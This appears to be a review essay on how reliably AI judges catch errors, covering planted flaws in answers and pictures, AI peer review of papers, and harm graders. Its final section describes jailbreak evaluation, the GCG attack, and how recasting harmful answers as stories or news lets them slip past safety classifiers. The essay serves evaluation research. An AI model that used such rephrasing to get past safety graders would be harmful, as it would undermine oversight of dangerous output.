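These levels measure the size of the damage, not its severity. Deleting one zero from a dose is character-level damage, but it can be more serious than swapping two sentences that work in either order, which is sentence-level damage.

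The benchmark uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead of a detection rate. The test takes the difference in score between each original and its damaged copy, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the drops outweigh the rises. Suppose a judge takes one point off 20 of 100 damaged texts and scores the other 80 the same as their originals. All 20 differences are drops, which would happen by chance about once in a million times, so the test gives a very strong result even though the judge missed 80% of the flaws. The test can show that a judge responds to damage, but not that it catches most of it.

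### Altered descriptions and generated pictures

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), by a team that partly overlaps with FBI's, repeated the FBI experiment with pictures and much newer judges. The team altered 1,726 written answers about pictures and 2,363 pictures generated from written prompts. They count 40 kinds of alteration, including one harmless kind with 992 examples. In one written answer, strawberries on a table became raspberries. In the generated pictures, a shop sign might read "COEFEE" instead of "COFFEE", or a shadow might point towards the light.

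The judges were four vision-language models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows their average results. "With criteria" means the judge gave separate verdicts on qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

| | Flaws missed, written answers | Harmless edits with no effect, written answers | Flaws missed, pictures | Harmless edits with no effect, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
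| Single score, simple prompt | 40% | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Single score, with criteria | 28% | 33% | 39% | 49% |
| Pairwise, simple prompt | 16% | 15% | 33% | 28% |
| Pairwise, with criteria | 14% | 15% | 23% | 14% |
| Reference | 19% | 23% | 27% | 34% |

Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison with criteria, based on how many flaws the judges missed, but the results for harmless edits cast doubt on that recommendation. A good judge would change its score for most flawed outputs and few harmless edits, but the two rates for each kind of output are close in every row. With a single score and a simple prompt, the judges changed their score for 60% of the flawed written answers and 54% of the harmless edits. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 58% and 57%.

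Part of the apparent benefit of adding criteria to a single score may come from chance. An error counts as detected if any of the relevant scores changes, and a judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one at random. Adding criteria reduced the share of errors missed in written answers from 40% to 28%, but it also reduced the share of harmless edits that left the scores unchanged, from 46% to 33%.

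These numbers may understate how good the judges are. The figures for single scores don't show whether a score rose or fell, so a harmless edit that raised the score would count against the judge. In pairwise comparison, some of the harmless edits that had an effect may be ones the judge preferred to the original. Some of the "harmless" edits were failed attempts to plant a flaw, which human checkers had decided not to penalise, and a judge that took a point off for one of these may simply have been stricter than the checkers. Even so, the miss rates alone overstate how well these judges tell a flaw from any other change.

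Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest flaws in most set-ups, but it had also written the original answers and the planted errors, which may have given it an advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks high on general leaderboards, yet with a simple pairwise prompt it missed 23% of the flaws in written answers, compared with Gemini's 13%. More reasoning reduced misses when judges gave single scores to written answers, but it generally made pairwise comparison worse.

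In the written answers, single scores worked worst for errors about what the picture shows and for errors of context or culture. An invented detail can even make an answer seem better. In one example, the altered description of a rainy street gives a pedestrian a bright red shopping bag that isn't in the picture, and a reader who doesn't check will probably find that description richer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that vision-language judges often favour the more informative answer, even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the picture.

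### Do judges miss the same errors as image metrics?

Partly, it seems, although the evidence is indirect because Khan and colleagues didn't run PSNR or SSIM on their pictures.

The judges found failures of scene coherence, such as clashing styles or a half-finished background, easiest to detect. These flaws tend to affect much of the frame, and metrics like PSNR also respond most to widespread flaws. When the judges had the unflawed picture as a reference, errors in written text were unexpectedly hard for them to detect. Two wrong letters on a sign in an otherwise identical picture barely change a score averaged over the whole image, and having the correct sign to compare with didn't reliably help the judges either.

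Physically implausible pictures were the hardest for judges in both single scoring and pairwise comparison, probably more because of the reasoning required than the size of the flaw. To see that a shadow is wrong, a judge has to work out where the light is coming from. A full-reference metric doesn't need to do this because it compares pixels with a picture in which the shadow is right, but it would treat the wrong shadow as just another small difference.

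The judges can compare a picture with its prompt, which no-reference metrics such as NIQE and MUSIQ don't use. This gives the judges a chance of noticing that the sign should say "COFFEE" even without a correct picture to compare it with.

### What a reference or a second answer adds

The best grading format differed between the two studies. Judges missed the fewest flaws with a reference in FBI and with pairwise comparison in the newer study.

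In pairwise comparison on FBI, GPT-4 Turbo missed more flaws through inconsistency than by calling both answers good. Its verdict changed in 458 of the 1,884 flawed pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and it called both answers good in 382. If newer judges depend less on the order, that alone would improve their pairwise results.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives a fairer comparison than the misses do. For GPT-4 Turbo and factual errors in FBI, it gives:

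| | Flaws detected | Harmless rewrites affected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, simple prompt | 46% | 29% | 17 points |
| Pairwise, detailed prompt | 58% | 28% | 30 points |
| Reference | 89% | 37% | 52 points |

The first two differences may be somewhat too small, because the harmless rewrites counted as affected can include some that the judge preferred to the original. Even so, having a reference seems to have helped GPT-4 Turbo tell false answers from sound ones, not just made it stricter.

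However, these references were far better than a company could expect to have. Each was the tested answer without the flaw, so the judge only had to find the difference between two nearly identical versions. Khan and colleagues made the task more realistic by generating new references that were correct but worded or drawn differently. With these, the miss rate on written answers rose from 15% to 19% for Gemini and from 22% to 23% for Qwen. On pictures, it fell from 22% to 16% for Gemini and from 28% to 17% for Qwen.

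Khan and colleagues conclude that judges of pictures benefit from references that look different, but their prompt could also explain the result. They prompt the judge to rate how closely the picture matches the reference, so a reference that looks different could lower every picture's score, flawed or not. The miss rate would then fall without the judge getting any better at finding flaws. To rule this out, they would need the false-alarm rate with the new references.

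Neither study tested an incomplete reference, which is probably the more common problem in practice. Suppose the reference for a question about a medicine lists three side effects. Two chatbots list all three, but one adds a real fourth and the other adds an invented one. The reference can't help the judge tell these answers apart. If the judge takes marks off for anything that isn't in the reference, it penalizes the better answer, and if it ignores additions, it misses the invented side effect. Even with complete references, GPT-4 Turbo withheld full marks from 37% of harmless rewrites, so answers with true additions would probably lose marks quite often.

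Pairwise comparison requires a second answer instead of a reference. In these tests, the second answer was always the first answer without the planted error. In ordinary use, it comes from another system and differs in many ways unrelated to the error. If both systems make the same mistake, the comparison can't reveal it, because the judge only has to pick the better answer.

### Are the planted errors worth catching?

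A judge that overlooks a typo may be right to give more weight to other qualities. Misspellings and grammatical errors make up 192 of the 1,884 flaws in FBI. In the newer study, one alteration replaced "orange tabby cat" with "feline" in an answer about where the cat was sitting. "Feline" is vaguer but still correct, so a judge could reasonably give the answer the same score.

Both teams had people check the alterations, and counted an alteration as a flaw only if the checkers thought it deserved a lower score. In FBI, 17 graduate students did the checking. Khan and colleagues also rejected flaws that were too obvious, which makes their test harder. But in both studies the checkers saw the original next to the altered version, along with an explanation of the intended error. A checker who has just read that "feline" is an error of over-generalisation will probably agree more readily than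 a teacher who comes across the word while marking.

Trivial alterations don't explain GPT-4 Turbo's poor result on FBI. With a single score and a simple prompt, it missed 48% of all the flaws. Of these flaws, 414 are clearly not trivial, because they involve a wrong name, a wrong number, a reversed fact or some other false statement. GPT-4 Turbo missed 216 of them, or 52%.

When given a reference, GPT-4 Turbo also tended somewhat to give lower scores to answers with more severe errors. It gave 72 of the 100 misspelled answers a score of 9 out of 10, which seems about right, and scored only 10 of them below 8. Of the 74 factual answers with a wrong number, 32 scored below 8.

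The objection does apply to one group of alterations, in which the answer wrongly assumes something about what the user wants. In 65 of these 81 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the altered answer in both orders. Either it favored the extra material or the checkers were too strict, and the counts are consistent with both explanations. Without this group, its pairwise miss rate for instruction errors falls from 61% to 51%.

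### Errors that models made by themselves

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that artificial mistakes can't test error detection in realistic conditions. They built the ReaLMistake benchmark from 900 answers that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B wrote without being told to make mistakes.

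Reliable labels are hard to get because people often disagree about whether a summary or an essay contains an error. Kamoi and colleagues therefore chose three tasks with clear rules. GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to write a maths problem that met several requirements, check every part of a claim against a passage, or answer a question that might contain a false premise. Fourteen experts spent about 90 hours on the labels, and a second expert verified each one. They found errors in about 62% of GPT-4's answers and 81% of Llama 2's.

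Twelve language models then judged whether each answer contained an error. The table shows the detection rates for two of the strongest models, averaged over four prompts, and for human experts, who judged a sample of 35 answers per task and model.

| | Maths problems | Checking claims | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4's answers | 60% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-4 judging Llama 2's answers | 87% | 55% | 62% |
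| Claude 3 Opus judging GPT-4's answers | 36% | 39% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus judging Llama 2's answers | 73% | 33% | 13% |
| Experts judging GPT-4's answers | 82% | 96% | 86% |
| Experts judging Llama 2's answers | 97% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 rarely raised a false alarm. On the claim-checking answers written by GPT-4, its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 95%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A less strict threshold would have caught more errors. Some weaker judges raised far too many false alarms. Llama 2 70B caught 83% of the errors in the same answers but also flagged roughly 85% of the sound ones, so its verdicts were essentially useless for telling the two apart.

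GPT-4 caught far more of Llama 2's errors than of its own. Claude 3 Opus caught fewer of Llama 2's errors than of GPT-4's on two of the three tasks, which suggests that GPT-4's result wasn't simply due to Llama 2 being a weaker model that made more obvious mistakes. The pattern is consistent with the idea that a judge overlooks mistakes it would have made itself, but GPT-4 may just have been unusually good at spotting a weaker model's errors.

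Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts or over several models didn't improve detection, and neither did giving the judge written steps to follow. Listing "error" before "no error" among the possible verdicts raised the average detection rate by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the wording, but had little effect on the strong models.

In ReaLMistake, GPT-4 missed 87% or more of GPT-4's errors on two tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo missed 54% of the planted factual errors in FBI. This suggests that natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones, but the two studies defined detection differently. FBI counted a deduction of even one point as a detection, whereas ReaLMistake required the judge to state that the answer contained an error. A direct test would give the same judge both kinds of error on the same task and ask it the same question about each.

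The judges in ReaLMistake date from early 2024 or earlier, and stronger models may well do better on the same answers. But newer judges still miss many planted errors in text, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in the MAWILE audit.

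## Detection of planted errors in scientific papers, and what prompts, tools and exact checks add

A scientific paper runs to thousands of words, and a reader may be able to spot an error in the abstract only by comparing it with a table ten pages later. Papers also contain many statements that are right or wrong regardless of a reader's opinion of the research. If the abstract says that a team studied 140 dwarf galaxies and the table lists 14, one of the two numbers is wrong. A tester who planted the extra zero can easily check whether a review points it out.

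The AAAI-26 conference ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

### An audit of twelve AI reviewers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 30 preprints, which are papers that their authors post online before peer review. Fifteen were in astrophysics and fifteen in machine learning. All appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the correct versions. The researchers made three faulty copies of each paper, with one error of each of four types per copy, and kept a clean copy to look for false alarms. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total. These examples come from the astrophysics papers:

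| | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A figure from a cited paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | Something "observed" in gas clouds becomes "predicted" by simulations | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract only | A 200-fold speed-up cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes instead of 4 | 14 galaxies become 140 |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | A formula adds a mass to a number without units |
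| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | A sentence mentions preliminary checks that appear nowhere else | The abstract says costs grow steeply, but the paper shows they barely grow |

A language model wrote the edits. A program then checked that each edit changed one unique piece of text and that the paper still compiled, but it did not check that the edit introduced an error. One of the published examples of a subtle citation error only removes the words "Schechter-like" from the description of a model. The shorter sentence is vaguer but still true, so a reviewer could reasonably pass it. If there are many edits like this, the reported detection rates for citation errors are too low.

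Six of the twelve systems were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions. Two more gave the same prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which lets it run programs and download papers. Three were automated reviewers from other teams. The twelfth, the researchers' own Skepthical, combines models from three companies with programs that check algebra and arithmetic. It also downloads cited papers to compare them with the reviewed paper's descriptions of them.

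| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
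| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Detection rates vary by about 50 percentage points across models given the same one-sentence prompt. The last two systems, small models fine-tuned on review data mostly from machine learning, found almost no errors even in machine learning papers. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, so teaching a small model to write like a reviewer doesn't seem to be enough to make it check a paper for errors.

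### From subtle to blatant

Detection rates usually rise with the severity of the error. The next table averages over the systems that found a meaningful share of the errors (ten systems in astrophysics and nine in machine learning).

| | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations, machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers, astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
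| Numbers, machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics, astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics, machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General, astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| General, machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

The general errors don't follow the pattern because the "subtle" ones are mostly typos and broken references, which are easy to notice and hardly matter. Invented evidence is classed as "clear", but it looks like ordinary prose and could mislead a reader. For general errors, the middle column is therefore a better guide to consequential flaws that are easy to overlook.

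Zubeldia and colleagues also checked whether a blatant error distracts reviewers from other errors in the same copy. They found no measurable effect. Reviewers detected 47% of errors when the worst of the other three in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. But every copy had four errors, so the test can't show how well reviewers would detect an error that was the only one in a copy.

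### Marking the reviews

Language models also decided whether a review had found a planted error. Three models from different companies voted, and one of them reconsidered uncertain cases with the full paper. The first vote was unanimous in 93.5% of cases. As a check, one of the researchers judged the reviews of a single paper without seeing the models' votes and agreed with 127 of their 132 decisions. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The detection rate for this paper was 34.8% according to the models and 31.1% according to the researcher, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

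The audit defines its "false-positive rate" as the share of a reviewer's flags on clean copies that the markers judged clearly false, which differs from the usual false-alarm rate. Most systems had rates below 10%, but a rate that low can still mean almost one false flag per paper. GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt raised 131 flags on the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and 12 were false. With the detailed prompt it raised 69 flags, and 9 were false. It raised fewer false flags with the detailed prompt, but its rate rose from 9% to 13% because its correct flags fell by a larger proportion.

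Mathematical flags were the least reliable. The markers judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. Skepthical had low overall false-flag rates of 2.8% and 4.0%, but the researchers used its own mathematics module to check every system's mathematical flags. A mistake in that module could raise a false flag and then confirm it, so the comparison may favour Skepthical.

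### What detailed instructions add

The detailed prompt contains Skepthical's nearly 6,000 words of operating instructions. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate in astrophysics from 36.7% to 53.3% and tripled Gemini's. GPT-5.5 gained less than one percentage point in astrophysics but 17 in machine learning.

Such a prompt could help by telling the model what to look for or by explaining how to find it. To separate these two effects, Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a 471-word version that lists the four types of error with a brief example of each. The table shows detection in astrophysics, with the share of false flags in brackets.

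| | One sentence | Short list | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |
| Claude Code | 28.8% (7.4%) | 53.1% (16.7%) | 61.0% (3.5%) |

For Claude, the short list accounts for almost all of the gain in detection, but it also produces far more false flags, mostly about mathematics. The full instructions bring these back down. But in machine learning, the single-call reviewers had similar shares of false flags with the short list and the full instructions, so the longer prompt isn't reliably more accurate.

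GPT-5.5 with the short list also nearly matched Skepthical's total, at 68.9% against 70.6% in astrophysics and 76.1% against 76.7% in machine learning. Neither difference is statistically significant. A single call with the one-sentence or full prompt cost about 50 cents per paper, while Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes.

Both longer prompts name the types of error that the researchers planted, which gives the reviewer a list of what the test covers. The gain would probably be smaller for errors that nobody thought to list.

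### When running code helps

Tool access alone didn't help. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code found fewer errors in both fields than a single call to the same model. In the astrophysics runs, it read each paper and replied without writing any multi-line scripts. With the full instructions, it wrote 21 Python scripts and did better on errors that a calculation can expose. The table compares systems with the full instructions on the astrophysics papers.

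| | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, single call | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, single call | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |

A short program can calculate that 13 hours divided by 200 is about 4 minutes, but it can't easily test whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence. Code made no reliable difference to the detection of general errors, or of any type of error in the machine-learning papers. Those papers contain less for code to check, with a median of 5 displayed equations compared with 12 in astrophysics.

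Algebra software contributed less to Skepthical's results than its design suggests. Of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical reported in astrophysics, only 7 appear in the section written by its mathematics module. Most came from the models that read the whole paper. The numerical module did better, finding 27 of 36 numerical errors. It missed the others because it never selected those statements for checking. Claude made these counts in a single pass, so they're approximate.

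### When reading the cited papers helps

A reviewer can catch a misquoted figure, such as 16.5% where the cited paper reports 14.3%, only by knowing the cited paper or looking it up. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did in the astrophysics runs, according to its logs. Skepthical, which must download them, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 27% for the other systems in the main comparison.

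This advantage disappeared in machine learning. Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with the full instructions each found 58% in a single call without access to the cited papers. This is partly because 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning were obvious to anyone who knew the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this difference accounts for about a quarter of the single-call models' improvement. The models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seems to be better, so retrieval helps most in fields where their knowledge is weakest.

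Even with retrieval, Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors. Its first pass checks at most ten statements per paper, and a second pass adds at most three more that look suspicious. The most common reason for a miss was that neither pass had selected the altered statement.

Skepthical and Claude Code with the full instructions tended to find different errors. In astrophysics, their detections of numerical and citation errors had a correlation of only about 0.04. If the detections were independent, using both systems would catch about 98% of the numerical errors (1 − 0.20 × 0.09) and 61% of the citation errors (1 − 0.53 × 0.73), but it would also combine their false flags. Adding a second model that works similarly may help less. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that criticisms overlapped in 21% of cross-reviewer pairs when both reviewers were AI systems, compared with 3% when both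 were human.

### Why other tests find fewer errors

The two open-weight models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, by Alharbi, did much worse. With an ordinary prompt, they found 12.1% of the errors planted in 55 machine-learning papers. Telling them to check the numbers in the abstract against the tables and the text against the figures raised this to 22.2%.

Detection rates varied greatly by type of error. When a paper claimed a "significant" improvement but gave a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05, Pixtral-Large detected the error about two-thirds of the time. That error is visible within one sentence. When a number in the abstract contradicted the results section, Pixtral-Large detected the error 36% of the time without figures, and Qwen2.5-VL detected it 1% of the time. Neither model detected any reversed trend, such as "accuracy degrades with depth"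 in a paper whose tables show an improvement. Detecting the last two kinds of error requires comparing separate parts of the paper.

Including the figures lowered detection with the ordinary prompt from 11% to 6% for Qwen and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral. It also led both models to score the papers more generously. Half of the reviews written without the figures still described them.

Alharbi counted a detection only if the review correctly identified both where the error was and what was wrong. Pixtral judged this for its own reviews and the other model's, and a human check of 63 decisions confirmed 92% of them. The instruction to check numbers and figures was used only on papers with planted errors, so the study can't show whether it also increased false alarms.

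In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to read a paper section by section while keeping a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve. Each criticism in its review must cite entries in that log. For example, the model can log a claim in the introduction of robustness across many domains, then return to it when the experiments turn out to cover only one. The model identified 27% of planted logical errors in its final reviews, compared with 21% for the best competing system. That rate is still low, but the task was to write a general review covering strengths, weaknesses and a score, and faulty reasoning is harder to check than a wrong total.

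Detection rates were low in *FLAWS* by Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) even though the models were searching specifically for errors, so a vague request can't explain the result. The benchmark consists of 713 errors planted in papers from a major machine-learning conference, and each error undermines one of the paper's main claims. Some papers appear twice, with a different error each time. Language models wrote the errors, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits. Each tested model returned a ranked list of passages likely to contain an error. GPT 5, the best of the five models, had the planted error among its first three passages 19.2% of the time and among its first ten 39.1% of the time. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 15.7% and 19.8%.

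The hit rule can therefore double a model's score without any change in the model. A longer list also gives the reader more passages to check, most of which probably have nothing to do with the planted error. A model gets no credit for listing a genuine mistake that was already in the paper. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers partly to make such mistakes less common.

These studies use different models, errors and rules for counting a hit, so their rates can't be ranked directly. Older or smaller models explain only part of the gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about 12% of the errors in the newer audit when given one sentence of instructions, the same rate as Alharbi's two models with an ordinary prompt.

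A reviewer who makes good criticisms may still miss many errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, and the ratings don't count problems that a reviewer failed to mention. The scientists also found that AI reviewers lost track of content across long papers and supplementary files.

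### Exact checkers for known kinds of error

An ordinary program can find some errors without a judge, for example by adding up a column or looking for duplicate references, and it gives the same answer every time. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes a set of such programs for medical manuscripts written with AI. The programs are called gates because a failed check stops the manuscript from moving to the next stage. One gate checks that the number of patients recruited, minus those excluded, equals the number analysed.

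The researchers planted 27 defects, one at a time, and compared the gates with a language model asked to list every problem it could find.

| | Planted | Found by the gates | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and sample sizes | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusions beyond the study design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting standards | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Style and analysis code | 14 | 14 | 2 |

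The totals, 27 against 11, exaggerate the difference. More than half of the defects are in the last row, which includes the overuse of dashes and a fixed file path in a script. Most reviewers wouldn't call the dashes an error, and the file path isn't in the text they read. Without that row, the model found 9 of 13 defects.

The gates' perfect score also doesn't indicate how many errors in real papers they would catch, because each planted defect was of a kind that one of the gates was written to find. The researchers counted whether that gate responded, which shows that the programs work as intended. Nam and colleagues say that their defects aren't a representative sample. They also left out the two tests that needed an internet connection, for invented references and wrong author names, although fabricated citations are one of the main problems the gates are meant to solve.

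The gates raised none of the targeted alarms on clean versions of the test material. But when the researchers ran them on three complete manuscripts, one gate wrongly reported a missing adjustment because its code assumed a different layout for the patient table.

ARATest, which He, Liu and Chen (2026) present in *From Prose to Properties*, can check a wider range of claims, but someone must first translate each claim into a precise test. One published paper states that a method trains 8.4 times faster than another. The test for this claim specifies which two training times to divide and how to round the result. The times in the paper's table are 5,128.3 and 592.1, whose ratio is 8.66, so the claim fails. The paper's authors confirmed the error, which no one had planted.

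The researchers also made 553 faulty versions of results tables from two papers, for example by swapping two values so that a claimed improvement no longer held. ARATest detected every fault and raised no false alarms on 19 sound controls. A language-model judge given the same claims and numbers found 342 faults, or 62%. With an exact calculator it found 319, or 58%, so arithmetic doesn't seem to have been its main difficulty. The judge got credit only if it rejected a table and named a comparison that the fault had broken, so it may have rejected some of the tables counted as misses for a different reason.

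This test starts after the translation, which is the hardest part. He and colleagues had an AI agent translate all 243 claims from 33 sets of research materials, mostly based on published papers. Only 54 of the translations were faithful and could be linked to the reported data. ARATest returned a verdict on 40 of those, about one in six of the original claims. Most of the other claims needed a different kind of check.

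The translation can also introduce errors. ARATest reported eight violated claims. Two were real mistakes in published papers, but four came from the AI-compiled version of the paper that ARATest checked. In a separate case, the published claim was correct, but the AI that compiled the data had swapped two column headings. Someone therefore has to compare each reported violation with the original paper before calling it an error.

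## Graders of harmful content

Evaluators who test whether a chatbot will help with dangerous requests usually report the share of its answers that a grader labels harmful. They often add a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and then call this share the attack success rate. If the grader misses a harmful answer, the model looks safer than it is, and if it labels a harmless answer harmful, the jailbreak looks more effective than it is.

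People can more easily disagree about whether an answer is harmful than about whether a number in an abstract is wrong. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model misbehave. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grader.

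### What each grader counts as harm

The simplest grader searches for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as harmful. One widely used list has 37 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "unethical" and "never", so a grader using it would count working instructions for a crime as a refusal if they contained the word "never".

HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, comes with its own classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. It is meant to flag an answer only if the answer is an unambiguous example of what the request asked for. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier instead labels whether the text is unsafe. The difference mattered when a model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard flagged the story for violence, but the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody.

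StrongREJECT gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, and evaluators choose the cutoff. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) credits StrongREJECT's developers with showing that many apparently successful jailbreaks are "empty", because the model doesn't refuse but says little that is useful.

When a general model such as GPT-4o does the grading, the definition of harm depends on the prompt. In the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, some prompts are one-line instructions to rate harm from 1 to 5, while others are rubrics with several rules.

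### Different graders on the same answers

Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The requests used a jailbreak called GCG, which adds a string of characters found by automated search. One of the researchers labelled 48 of the answers harmful.

| | Harmful answers found (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 |
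| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 32 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 41 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 39 | 8 |

OpenAI Moderation, a general content filter, finds only about a quarter of the harmful answers. It agrees with the human labels on 92% of all answers, which is less than the 95% a grader would reach by passing everything.

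The choice of grader can also change which model looks safer. The attack succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%) according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, mainly because it missed 14 of Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to detect toxic language, but it found none of the 48 harmful answers, most of which gave harmful instructions in polite language.

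All of these figures depend on one person's labels. Some of the "misses" are disagreements about what counts as harm, especially for fake news, where the labelling rule required that the text could plausibly do damage.

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models prompted to judge, using 596 answers that three people had labelled. Recall is the detection rate, and the last two columns are calculated from Gao's figures.

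| | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

Human labellers judged about 45% of these answers harmful. An evaluator using the smallest judge would have reported an attack success rate of 3%, and one using the classifier would have reported 53%.

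Gao concludes that the classifier flags too many harmless answers and the prompted judges miss too many harmful ones, and recommends a dedicated classifier. But the judges were small models running at reduced numerical precision, with a single untuned prompt that allowed only a one-word answer. In the test by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o found 67% to 85% of the harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier found 56% of the harmful answers in that test, compared with 97% in Gao's. It may have had an advantage in Gao's test because HarmBench's developers assembled those answers to validate the classifier.

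Llama Guard 3 has a more consistent record. It found 45 of the 48 harmful answers above. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a check against two human raters showed that it missed no harmful answers but raised five false alarms among 97 answers. Most of the harmful answers in these tests openly complied with a harmful request.

### The same harm in a different style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether the style of an answer affects graders' verdicts. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three ways: as a bullet list, in the tone of a news report, and as a story. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the graders' verdicts agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table compares the original answers with the stories.

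| | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 24 percentage points, the largest increase in the test, so it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers. News style doubled its miss rate to 24%, while bullet lists made little difference to any grader.

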